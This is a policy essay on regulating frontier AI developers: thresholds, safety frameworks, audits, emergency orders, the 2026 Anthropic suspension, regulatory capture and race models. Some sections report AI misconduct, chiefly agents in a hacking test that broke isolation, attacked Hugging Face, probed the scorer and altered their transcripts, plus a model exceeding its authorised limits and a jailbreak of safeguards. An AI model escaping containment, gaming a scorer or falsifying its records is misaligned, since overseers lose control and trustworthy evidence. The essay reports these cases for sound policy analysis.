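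Supporters of regulating AI companies rather than individual models compare those companies to banks. Regulators approve a drug as a product because it stays the same after it leaves the factory, but they supervise a bank as an institution because its risks depend on how it behaves every day. A widely used AI system is more like a bank, since its developer keeps changing it and attackers keep looking for weaknesses. Frontier companies also change less often than models do, so lawmakers would not have to update the trigger for regulation as often.

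Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that a developer might divide its spending among several companies, but argue that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be easy to spot among so few firms. They are probably right, and the FRONTIER Act's rule on affiliates shows how a law can deal with the problem.

Measuring the spending may be harder. Google would have to separate research on general-purpose AI from its work on search, advertising and chips, and it would have an incentive to classify borderline projects as something else. Under the sample law, it also matters whether a developer is aiming at abilities comparable to "typical human cognition", which is at least as vague as the definition of training compute. These disputes would matter little for a company that spends $20 billion a year, but they could determine whether the law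 covers a company near the threshold.

The more serious weakness is that dangerous abilities may spread beyond the frontier companies that a spending threshold identifies. If a capable model costs $1 million to copy, the company that copies it may spend far less than a $1 billion threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this and say they have no "very good answer". They suggest preparing society for such models, for example by making critical infrastructure harder to attack, and think the frontier companies would still need their own rules.

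Lawmakers can require both triggers or either one. Under the FRONTIER Act, the main duties apply only if a developer trains a model above 10²⁶ and also passes the money tests. This spares small firms, but it also leaves out companies that spend heavily but keep their models below the compute threshold, and laboratories without revenue whose models exceed it. Requiring either trigger would close those gaps but cover more companies, including some that pose little danger.

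Neither version would cover a start-up that spends $2 million and uses 10²⁴ operations to train a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen. The Commission could designate the model only if it were general-purpose and matched the most advanced general-purpose models in capabilities or impact, and someone would first have to notice it.

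## What must a developer do once its model is covered?

No current law in Europe or the United States forbids a developer from training a model above a compute threshold. Depending on the law, a developer that does so may have to publish and follow a safety policy, let outsiders test its model, or satisfy a government that can stop the release. American states have mostly required published policies. The federal government has no frontier AI law, but in June 2026 it forced two of Anthropic's models off the market.

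### Following a published framework

Suppose Birch, the laboratory in the earlier cloud example, earns $600 million a year and is about to finish a training run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations. California's SB 53 requires it to publish a safety framework on its website explaining how it tests for catastrophic abilities, protects its model weights from theft and responds to accidents. When Birch releases the model, it must publish a report on the risks. If a serious incident follows, it must tell the state's emergency services office within 15 days, and must alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

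SB 53 mostly requires Birch to keep commitments it wrote itself. If the company decides that only a very advanced ability to design pathogens calls for stricter safeguards, it can comply with the law by following that rule, even though the rule is weak.

The FRONTIER Act, the House bill whose spending tests appeared in the last section, would add a minimum standard. A new Commerce Department official would have 180 days to set requirements that every large developer's framework must meet, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. The bill targets any single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage, because a model helped make a weapon, committed a serious crime without real human oversight, or escaped control. Frameworks would also have to cover a developer's internal use of its models, such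 as the unreleased model in the Hugging Face attack.

The leading companies wrote safety frameworks before any law required them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels of dangerous ability. A model at the High level needs strong safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model for cybersecurity. This changed how OpenAI released the model but did not prevent the release. Two days later, OpenAI began releasing it to selected organisations, and by the company's own account the public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

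Anthropic once promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that promise and rewrote the policy around published safety roadmaps and risk reports. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Axios reported in August that OpenAI would also rewrite its safety rules, after the Hugging Face attack.

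### Outside testers

Frontier companies already give government scientists early access to some models. Before Anthropic launched Fable 5, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to get round its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

No American law required this testing. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), keeps early government access to models voluntary. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted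 partners. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration And House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*.

OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law would make government tests compulsory. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American counterpart of the British institute, would evaluate the most capable models before release. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that CAISI could not block a release, and that the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore depend on CAISI having enough staff to finish its evaluations on time.

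Illinois relies on private auditors. Its SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier developers, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026). A compliance audit can show that a developer ran the tests it promised, but not that they were the right tests.

Other proposals try to make auditors more trustworthy. As introduced in 2025, California's AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and let the public report their misconduct. SB 813, also from California, would have let private bodies approved by the attorney general certify AI models. A certified developer would have gained a defence in injury lawsuits.

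Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposed a similar bargain. Developers could opt in to oversight by a government-supervised private certifier and in return be protected from lawsuits over what customers did with their models. Several certifiers would compete on cost, methods and technical standards, so Birch might pick the most lenient one. Ball includes safeguards against this, but the certifiers would still have the incentive that led Gujarat's pollution auditors to report false readings when the factories chose and paid them.

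The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers, those in its strictest tier, to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department in addition to undergoing the annual audit. The verifier could see unredacted records at any time. It would judge whether the developer's safeguards were good enough, as well as whether the developer had followed its own rules. If it found an imminent risk of catastrophe, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary.

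The developer would choose its own verifier, although the bill requires verifiers to show that they are independent of the AI industry. The department would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had checked turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the developer ignored. However, the text filed in the US House of Representatives would protect verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Few organisations would probably take on the work without some protection, but this protection would leave the threat of losing a licence as the main reason for a verifier to be careful.

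The standard is also hard to apply. A verifier would have to decide whether a model's safeguards are strong enough for its expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks, and there is no accepted way to weigh the value of a better coding assistant against a small chance of an epidemic.

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. It is weaker than Illinois's law, which at least makes skipping an audit illegal.

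### Blocking or reversing a release

The 2023 licensing proposals would have required developers to get permission in advance. Altman suggested licensing to the Senate, and that September Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published an outline under which an independent body would license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models. Congress never passed it.

In June 2026 Amodei revived part of the idea in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compares frontier models to aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration must approve before they carry passengers. Under his proposal, an independent body would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks.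 Amodei would limit this power to those four dangers and add protections against political favouritism. The testers could work for a government agency or for private bodies that the government inspects.

He also said Anthropic had not asked for this earlier because in 2023 and 2024 it could see that AI might become dangerous but not how, so detailed rules would probably have missed the real risks. It therefore backed laws that made developers disclose their safety work, including SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. He argued that the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model had changed the situation.

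Under Amodei's plan, a model that failed its tests could be kept off the market. The FRONTIER Act would instead let a release go ahead unless the commerce secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk. In that case, an emergency order could suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use.

Suppose the secretary decides that Birch's new model is about to help criminals attack power grids. The secretary would normally have to warn Birch and let it fix the problem, but could skip the warning if there was no time. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. Birch would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary would have to decide within 30 days of that request and show adequate evidence for the order. The secretary could then issue a final order with written findings. It would last 90 days, and each renewal would need new findings. Birch could face fines of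 up to $10 million a day for each violation, and criminal charges for a wilful one.

The secretary could also restrict only part of Birch's model, such as its hacking features or access for certain users. Unless the order said otherwise, it would also cover later models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs. This would close one of the gaps left by compute thresholds, because the order would cover a small distilled model however little compute it used.

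Birch's protections would be weaker in the first weeks. Courts could hear only constitutional claims against a provisional order until a final one replaced it. A judge could then overturn the final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, which gives the secretary wide discretion on technical questions. If the provisional order lapsed, Birch might lose up to 45 days of sales without a judge ever considering whether the order was justified.

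Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and to fine a developer that refuses.

The American bill may change considerably. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and that Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. The new version would add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes competing bills that would go further. One would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public, and another would require developers to be able to shut their systems down.

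### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The government showed in June 2026 that it could stop a release without any of these laws. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about a way to get round Fable 5's safeguards. Senior officials asked Amodei to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and he refused. On 12 June, two days after Amodei had called for mandatory testing, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model.

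The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but gave no reason for the restrictions, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not identify foreign users in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone.

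On 26 June the Commerce Department let about 100 approved American organisations use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted all the controls. Lutnick kept the right to bring them back. In return, Anthropic had promised to look for and report security risks and to work with the government on release plans for current and future models, according to Cybersecurity News (2026).

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed ten days before the suspension, did not forbid licensing, although law firms had reported that it expressly rejected mandatory licensing. Section 3 only sets up the voluntary testing programme, and Section 3(c) provides that nothing "in this section" authorises a licensing requirement for new AI models. Section 5 leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact, and Lutnick relied on such powers over exports.

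The suspension still contradicted the order's policy as most readers understood it. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* called export control "the fastest and least answerable instrument" available. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and were not legally required to.

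The export order worked much like a licence. Anthropic could not sell the models normally without permission, officials decided which customers could have one of the models, and the company made promises about future releases to get the controls lifted. But an ordinary licensing system publishes its criteria and lets rejected applicants appeal. Neither Anthropic nor its customers had these protections. Legion LegalTech sued the government over the harm to its developers in Canada.

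The legal basis is also uncertain. The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. An essay in the Harvard Law Review's online series discusses whether a company exports anything when a person abroad types a question and receives an answer. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) found the government's authority plausible but the facts unclear.

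Jassy's reported role makes the missing evidence more serious. Amazon owns part of Anthropic and also sells its own models, so it had commercial interests on both sides. There is no evidence that these interests influenced the warning, but the public could not judge whether the warning justified the suspension because the department had published no findings.

Later in June the White House also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of customers that officials had vetted. OpenAI agreed, although it had not planned to restrict access. Dean Ball, who was about to join OpenAI, complained that the rules for getting approval kept changing and were "always a secret, even to the administration itself", according to Lau and colleagues.

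*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that the United States lacks both a trusted way to judge a model's risk and remedies proportionate to that risk. The FRONTIER Act would supply some of this. It would require the secretary to state the basis for an order at the start, send it to Congress within three days and say what the developer must do to have the order lifted. The Act's emergency orders would become the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

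An administration might still use export controls and cite concern about foreign spying. The bill's process also might not have been faster for Anthropic, since the suspension lasted 18 days and the secretary would have 30 days after a hearing request just to decide.

### What tests have caught and missed

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026 but shelved it in September because of internal safety tests. The model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do, Reuters reported, citing The Wall Street Journal. This shows that a developer will sometimes give up a valuable release because of a bad test result. It is weaker evidence of how developers would respond to such results under less pressure, because OpenAI was already under intense scrutiny over the Hugging Face attack, and the decision was entirely its own.

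That attack shows how a test can become dangerous. METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI agents can do, investigated it and reported in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's automated scorer worked.

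ExploitGym was meant to measure hacking ability, and the agents displayed it, but the containment around the test and the monitoring failed. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents only on 20 July. The agents had also altered the transcripts of their work, which damaged the evidence that evaluators rely on.

The FRONTIER Act would cover incidents of this kind, since developers would have to report any "loss of control" of a frontier model. They would also have to report a model that deceived them to get around their controls, if this greatly increased the risk of catastrophe, unless the deception occurred in a test designed to provoke it. ExploitGym tested for hacking, so that exception probably would not have applied. Representative Suhas Subramanyam wants to add containment requirements to the bill (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker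 pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

Fable 5 is a less clear case. Testers had found no universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities, and the technique that led to the suspension was much narrower. As Anthropic understood it, someone asked the model to read a particular set of code and fix the flaws, and it found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic said other public models could find them too, without a jailbreak. If that is right, the tests before release had not missed much. But Anthropic had an incentive to play the problem down, and the government did not publish its evidence.

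### Can tests this immature decide anything?

Khan mainly objects that much of OpenAI's blueprint depends on measurements that do not exist. Researchers have no agreed way to measure loss of control or how far AI has begun to improve itself. They have not settled on methods even for hacking and biological weapons. OpenAI proposes that CAISI develop the methods, but CAISI would do so with the companies whose models it has to measure. The same objection applies to Amodei's plan, because loss of control and automated research are two of the four dangers he names.

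Amodei's comparison with aircraft is weakest here. An aviation inspector knows how much stress a wing must survive, but there is no equivalent figure for a chatbot's resistance to jailbreaks. The Fable 5 dispute shows what can happen without one. The White House at first wanted Anthropic to guarantee that nobody could get round the safeguards on any of its frontier models. Security experts said this might be impossible, and Anthropic thought applying such a standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic has since begun work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a shared scale for jailbreak severity. Such a scale would be useful, but all four companies sell AI and would be writing it for their own products.

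Supporters of tests can reply that regulators do not need a perfect measure to act on a terrible result. An unreliable test is much better at showing that a model is dangerous than at showing that it is safe. GPT-6.1 Astra's failure to respect its limits was a good reason to hold it back, even if nobody could have said exactly how well it needed to do. A pass deserves less trust, because testers may not have asked the right question and the model may behave differently once millions of people use it. A law could let a bad result delay a release without treating a good one as proof of safety or a defence in court. SB 813 and Ball's proposal instead offer legal protection in return for certification.

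Because tests are still immature, Ball proposes that certifiers compete, which he expects to produce better methods faster than a single agency would. The FRONTIER Act has some of this flexibility, since each verifier would propose its own tests for approval and could lose its licence if new technology made those tests obsolete. Khan is less sure that the country needs private verifiers. She argues that, with only about five frontier laboratories, a government body might be quicker and more independent.

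Another weakness of published frameworks is that developers can change them. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause when keeping it would have been expensive, and a later audit would check the company only against the new, weaker text. Khan adds that developers could cite trade secrets or security to black out almost anything in their reports. She suggests confidentially filing a complete copy with a regulator.

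Developers should reasonably have some freedom to rewrite their frameworks, because a framework written for last year's models may test for the wrong things. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act require the developer to publish its reasons within 30 days of an important change, but this helps only if someone can act on the explanation. Under SB 53, no official can reject a framework just because it is weaker than the one it replaces. The FRONTIER Act's minimum requirements would give officials a basis for doing so if the Commerce Department set them high enough.

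## Do threshold rules protect the largest companies?

Each audit or minimum standard that lawmakers add to a safety framework makes it more expensive to follow. Critics of threshold tools therefore suspect that the rules will protect the companies that can afford them. They usually call this regulatory capture, but the complaint combines four claims that need different evidence:

- Compliance has a fixed cost, which weighs more on a small company than on a large one.
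- Licences keep newcomers out, because nobody can sell a model without permission.
- Large companies help write the rules.
- Large companies ask for rules in order to block their rivals.

A company might ask for a threshold rule purely out of self-interest and still be one of the few that have to pay to comply with it, so its motive alone doesn't show whether the rule protects it.

### What compliance costs

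If a safety law cost every developer $2 million a year in testers, lawyers and reports, it would take 20% of the budget of a start-up that spends $10 million and 0.002% of the budget of a company that spends $100 billion. Tim Wu, a law professor and former antitrust adviser to President Biden, argued in November 2023 that established companies can pay lawyers and experts to work through complicated rules and start-ups usually can't, in an article the Star Tribune reprinted as *How much regulation of AI is too much?* (2023). He expected the strictest rules to leave only "companies like Google, Microsoft, Apple and their closest partners" in the market.

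The main duties of SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not apply to companies below 10²⁶ operations or $500 million in revenue, so a start-up under either threshold pays nothing. If compliance costs $2 million a year, the smallest covered company spends 0.4% of its revenue on it. Under the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion spending test, three years of compliance at that rate would add at most 0.6% to a covered developer's AI spending.

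A ten-person start-up is very unlikely to meet the American financial thresholds, and Heim and Koessler estimate that training a model with 10²⁶ operations costs about $70 million. Many of the industry's critics leave this out. Eric Miller, a technology adviser in Washington, wrote in *Anthropic Armageddon* (Washington Examiner, 2026) that Anthropic can staff a complex compliance system and "a ten-person start-up cannot". He compared Amodei's proposals to letting makers of brand-name drugs design the approval process for generic ones.

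The criticism is more justified for the EU's rules, which have no financial test. On the same estimate, a training run at the EU's threshold costs only about $7 million, so a $2 million compliance bill would add nearly 30%. As chips get cheaper, the same run might cost half as much in about two years, and the bill would then add nearly 60%. A threshold set only in operations therefore reaches poorer companies every year, even if the law stays the same.

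### When a start-up crosses the line

An exemption also creates a jump in costs at the point where it ends. Birch, the hypothetical laboratory from earlier sections, now has $600 million in annual revenue. When its revenue was just under $500 million, SB 53's main duties did not apply to it. If those duties cost $2 million a year and Birch keeps 20 cents of profit from each extra dollar of sales, $10 million in new sales would cover them, so avoiding the duties would not be a sensible reason to stop growing.

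If the duties cost $20 million, Birch needs $100 million in new sales to cover them, so at $600 million in sales it earns only what it earned just below the line. It might then delay a large training run, or sell itself to a company that already has the auditors and security staff. A sale should worry competition authorities more, because a rule meant to spare small companies would have led one of them to sell itself to a larger company.

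Lawmakers can soften the jump by adding duties in stages. The FRONTIER Act partly does this by reserving its strictest duties for the largest developers. SB 53 and the RAISE Act use the previous year's revenue, which gives a growing company some warning.

### What happened after Europe's privacy law

The American threshold laws are too new to show any effect on competition. The best evidence on how regulation changes a digital market comes from the GDPR, which authorities began to enforce on 25 May 2018.

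*Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) followed more than 27,000 popular websites through that year. Most websites use outside vendors to sell advertising, count visitors or host content, and those vendors often receive personal data. The researchers visited each site repeatedly, through a connection that appeared to come from a user in France, and recorded which vendors' servers the page contacted. A week after enforcement began, the average number of vendors per site had fallen 15%, from 14.5 to 12.4.

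The cuts left the market for web vendors more concentrated. The researchers measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the companies' percentage shares and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. The index rose by 17% for all web vendors together, from 146 to 171, and by 25% in advertising, from 348 to 436. The overall figures are very low, partly because sites use many vendors at once. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, and then dropped one of them, kept Google's 98.9% of the time.

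By the end of 2018, vendor use and overall concentration had returned to their starting levels, though advertising remained 6.3% more concentrated. Vendor use had been growing before the law, so some of the recovery may have been ordinary growth. Regulators also issued few fines in 2018, and websites may have become less strict about complying. The researchers had no price data, so they could not tell whether Google used its larger share to charge more.

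Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, tracked more than 110,000 websites from a year before the GDPR took effect until six months after. Google's share of the whole vendor market rose by only about 0.3 percentage points, from 29.7%. Its share of visitor analytics rose by 1.4 points, from 39%, while its share of video players fell. Google lost business too, but less than its competitors did. The researchers did not claim that the GDPR caused all of these changes, since other events could have coincided with it.

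*Before and after GDPR* (2021) reports that GDPR had no large effect on the spread of tracking software in UK Android apps, where Google and Facebook stayed dominant. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a research review, cites the 17% increase and concludes that smaller firms are increasingly at a disadvantage. But that increase had disappeared within about six months, so it is too weak to support the conclusion.

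The GDPR, which helped Google here, is a data rights law. In his article, Wu asked Congress to pass online privacy laws instead of rules on speculative dangers, but the GDPR covers small organisations as well as large ones. Data rights laws therefore deserve at least as much suspicion over fixed costs as a threshold that exempts every company below $500 million.

The GDPR research also points to a problem that an exemption would not fix. Websites could be liable for a vendor's violations, so they may have kept well-known vendors because those looked safer. A hospital buying an AI model could likewise prefer a developer with a published audit. A start-up below the threshold needs no audit, but it might lose the hospital's business because it doesn't have one. It could pay for an audit voluntarily, but it would then spend the same 20% of its budget.

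### Licences and delays

A company can spend heavily on compliance and still be refused a licence. Under the licensing agency that Altman proposed to the Senate in 2023, an investor would have to decide whether to fund a $70 million training run without knowing whether the agency would allow the model to be sold. An established developer would face the same uncertainty about its next model but would still have income from its last one. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024) called licensing impractical and anti-competitive, and preferred enforceable standards with a dedicated regulator.

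No American frontier AI law now in force requires a licence, but the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would hurt some companies more than others. Google could keep selling advertising during a 45-day suspension of its newest model, while a laboratory with a single product might be unable to pay its staff.

Rules can also hurt small companies they don't apply to, because many of these companies build on models that someone else trained, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5. Miller's best point is that if safety testing kept open-weight models off the market, these companies would have to buy access from Anthropic or one of its few competitors. Restricting releases creates that danger, but requiring developers to publish a framework does not.

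### Who writes the rules

The claim that large companies help write the rules is the easiest to support. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that AI is so prone to regulatory capture because the technology changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and those companies know much more than their regulators. Lawmakers who know they lack expertise ask for it, and much of it comes from the dominant firms. Ball adds that this need not be corrupt. He also expects groups outside the industry whose income AI threatens, such as universities, lawyers and health care companies, to want to influence a central regulator.

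The AI Now Institute objects more to industry control of the standards than to barriers against start-ups. It notes that the British and American AI safety institutes developed many of their testing standards with companies such as Anthropic and Scale AI, which sells data and testing services to AI developers. People also move between government and industry. Wilcox (2026), in a hostile opinion piece, *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*, notes that Anthropic has hired former Biden officials, including Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, argues that "capture" is too mild a word because big business originated the regulations.

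Industry influence probably does more to protect the leading companies from strict regulation than from new competitors. SB 53's $500 million exemption would be an unlikely choice if they had designed the law to keep start-ups out. The law's reliance on commitments that developers write themselves seems more likely to reflect their influence.

### What the companies have lobbied for

Wu suspected it was no coincidence that the largest companies and their partners were the strongest advocates of AI regulation. If they wanted rules to block rivals, we would expect them to have kept asking for them.

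The largest AI companies have not consistently supported threshold rules. Fifteen months after Altman's testimony, OpenAI was lobbying against SB 1047, a California bill, later vetoed, that would have required documentation and safety reviews from developers of the most advanced models. Anthropic first opposed the bill, then told Governor Newsom that its "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though Anthropic said it was not certain of this. In November 2023, Axios reported on a letter in which Meta joined the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the start-up investor Y Combinator, Hugging Face and others in criticizing the reporting requirements in Biden's executive order.

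OpenAI continued to oppose separate state rules and ask for a federal law instead. Then, on 9 September 2026, two months after its agents attacked Hugging Face and while it was preparing to go public, it called for mandatory national rules before Congress adjourned in December. It also backed four California bills, some of which it said it had reconsidered because of a recent jump in capabilities, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reports that OpenAI had lobbied against some of these bills.

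Most of those bills would place little burden on OpenAI. Newsom signed two of them, SB 813 and AB 1405, on the day of the announcement. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026), SB 813 has a state agency set criteria for independent evaluators but does not itself require developers to hire one, and AB 1405 regulates the auditors. A third bill would require companies that make synthetic DNA to carry out screening. Only the fourth, on companion chatbots, would impose risk assessments and child-safety audits on AI services themselves.

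The spending is also hard to reconcile with a single plan. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) counts about $7.5 million in federal lobbying by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia from July to September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. The companies' own filings total only $5.79 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026), which attributes the gap to different accounting methods. Either total is a record for the three, but older companies have spent this much for years. Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter on its own, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026).

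Much more money has gone into elections. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders gave it $50 million. Anthropic has given at least $40 million to Public First Action, which wants to stop Congress from displacing state AI laws. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reports these figures and says OpenAI called the Brockmans' gift personal. The New York Times has reported that the couple backed out of giving another $25 million.

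AI Now describes companies that support regulation when it is popular and resist it when a particular bill would bind them. That description fits OpenAI's record better than Wu's suspicion does. It fits Anthropic less well, since the state laws that Anthropic is paying to preserve include SB 53, which covers Anthropic. Anthropic may also expect strict rules to bring it customers, and no filing can show what its executives want. The opponents also have interests. Andreessen Horowitz invests in OpenAI and many start-ups, and Meta has released open-weight models that a testing regime might restrict.

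Motives are a poor guide to whether a rule is good. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* pointed out in 2023 that not every safety rule amounts to regulatory capture, and that even challengers to the leading companies were asking the government to act. For each provision, it is more useful to ask who has to pay, whether an official can refuse permission, and whether the company gets protection from lawsuits in return. AI Now's complaint about the original SB 813 concerned this protection from lawsuits.

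OpenAI's own proposal would base duties on what a model can do, not on the size of the company, but it would also limit them to a handful of well-funded laboratories and spare start-ups, small developers and open models. At the moment these aims are nearly the same, because only rich laboratories can build the most capable models. They will conflict once a small company can copy a dangerous ability for $1 million. Lawmakers would then have to exempt that company or make it pay for the same tests as OpenAI. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists "pre-deployment evaluation gates" among the requests. If a model must pass such a gate before anyone can sell it, the gate is effectively a licence, and a $10 million start-up would have reason to fear it.

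## Does more competition make AI more dangerous?

Critics of threshold rules object when compliance costs keep a start-up from building frontier models. Some researchers are less sure this is a loss, because each extra company in a race gives the others another reason to hurry. If they are right, antitrust enforcement that adds frontier developers could raise the chance of a catastrophe, and a merger between two such developers could lower it.

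### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model this argument mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random from 0 to µ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, because precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, however careful the losing teams were.

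A high µ means ability matters much more than cutting corners. A second number, the "enmity" e, measures how much a team minds losing. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If e is 1, a team finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If µ and e both equal 1 and neither of two teams knows its own capability or the other's, both choose the same safety level s, so each wins half the time. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the team gains 0.01 × s. The higher chance of disaster in the half of cases it would have won anyway reduces its payoff by 0.005. At s = 0.8 the gain is 0.008, so both teams cut safety. They stop at s = 0.5, where the two effects are equal, and a disaster then happens half the time. Both teams would have been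 better off if neither had cut safety.

With n teams, the same reasoning gives s = µ/(e × n), capped at 1, which means complete safety. The table shows the chance of disaster for µ = 1, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% |
| Only its own | 67% | 56% | 83% |
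| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 83% |

Reducing hostility between teams always lowers the risk. Adding teams usually raises it, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

The risk also rises when teams know how capable they and their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak takes chances, and a leader that sees a rival close behind lowers its safety to stay ahead. If e is 1 and everyone knows that the leader is ahead by 0.3, the leader's safety level is only 0.3.

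Armstrong and his colleagues concluded that encouraging teams to merge would be the most helpful way to reduce their number. That conclusion depends on there being a single winner, on safety always slowing a team down, and on values of µ and e that nobody has measured.

### Where newer models disagree

Economists have recently modeled the race in more detail. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), companies divide limited resources between speed and safety, and as the number of companies grows, more of the industry's resources go to speed. Above a certain number, they all race even though each expects to end up worse off. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the economists work, explains that a company that drops out would still suffer the catastrophe, so it may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic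 Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result, in which a larger possible catastrophe does not deter anyone.

In the model in Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the chance of catastrophe rises from 53% with two racing laboratories to 75% with three and 81% with four. These figures are not forecasts, because Gan fitted the model to reproduce the 75%, which comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

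Gan's most useful result for competition policy is that reducing the advantage of being first could offset the risk added by a third lab. In the main version of the model, a lab a year ahead of a rival has 2.5 times the rival's odds of winning the market. If a year's lead multiplied the odds by only about 1.6, the chance of catastrophe with three labs would be 49%, slightly lower than with two labs and the original odds. Gan suggests that a lead might not settle who wins if customers can switch to a later model. Gan does not study interoperability rules, but rules that make switching easier could plausibly slow the race without removing a competitor.

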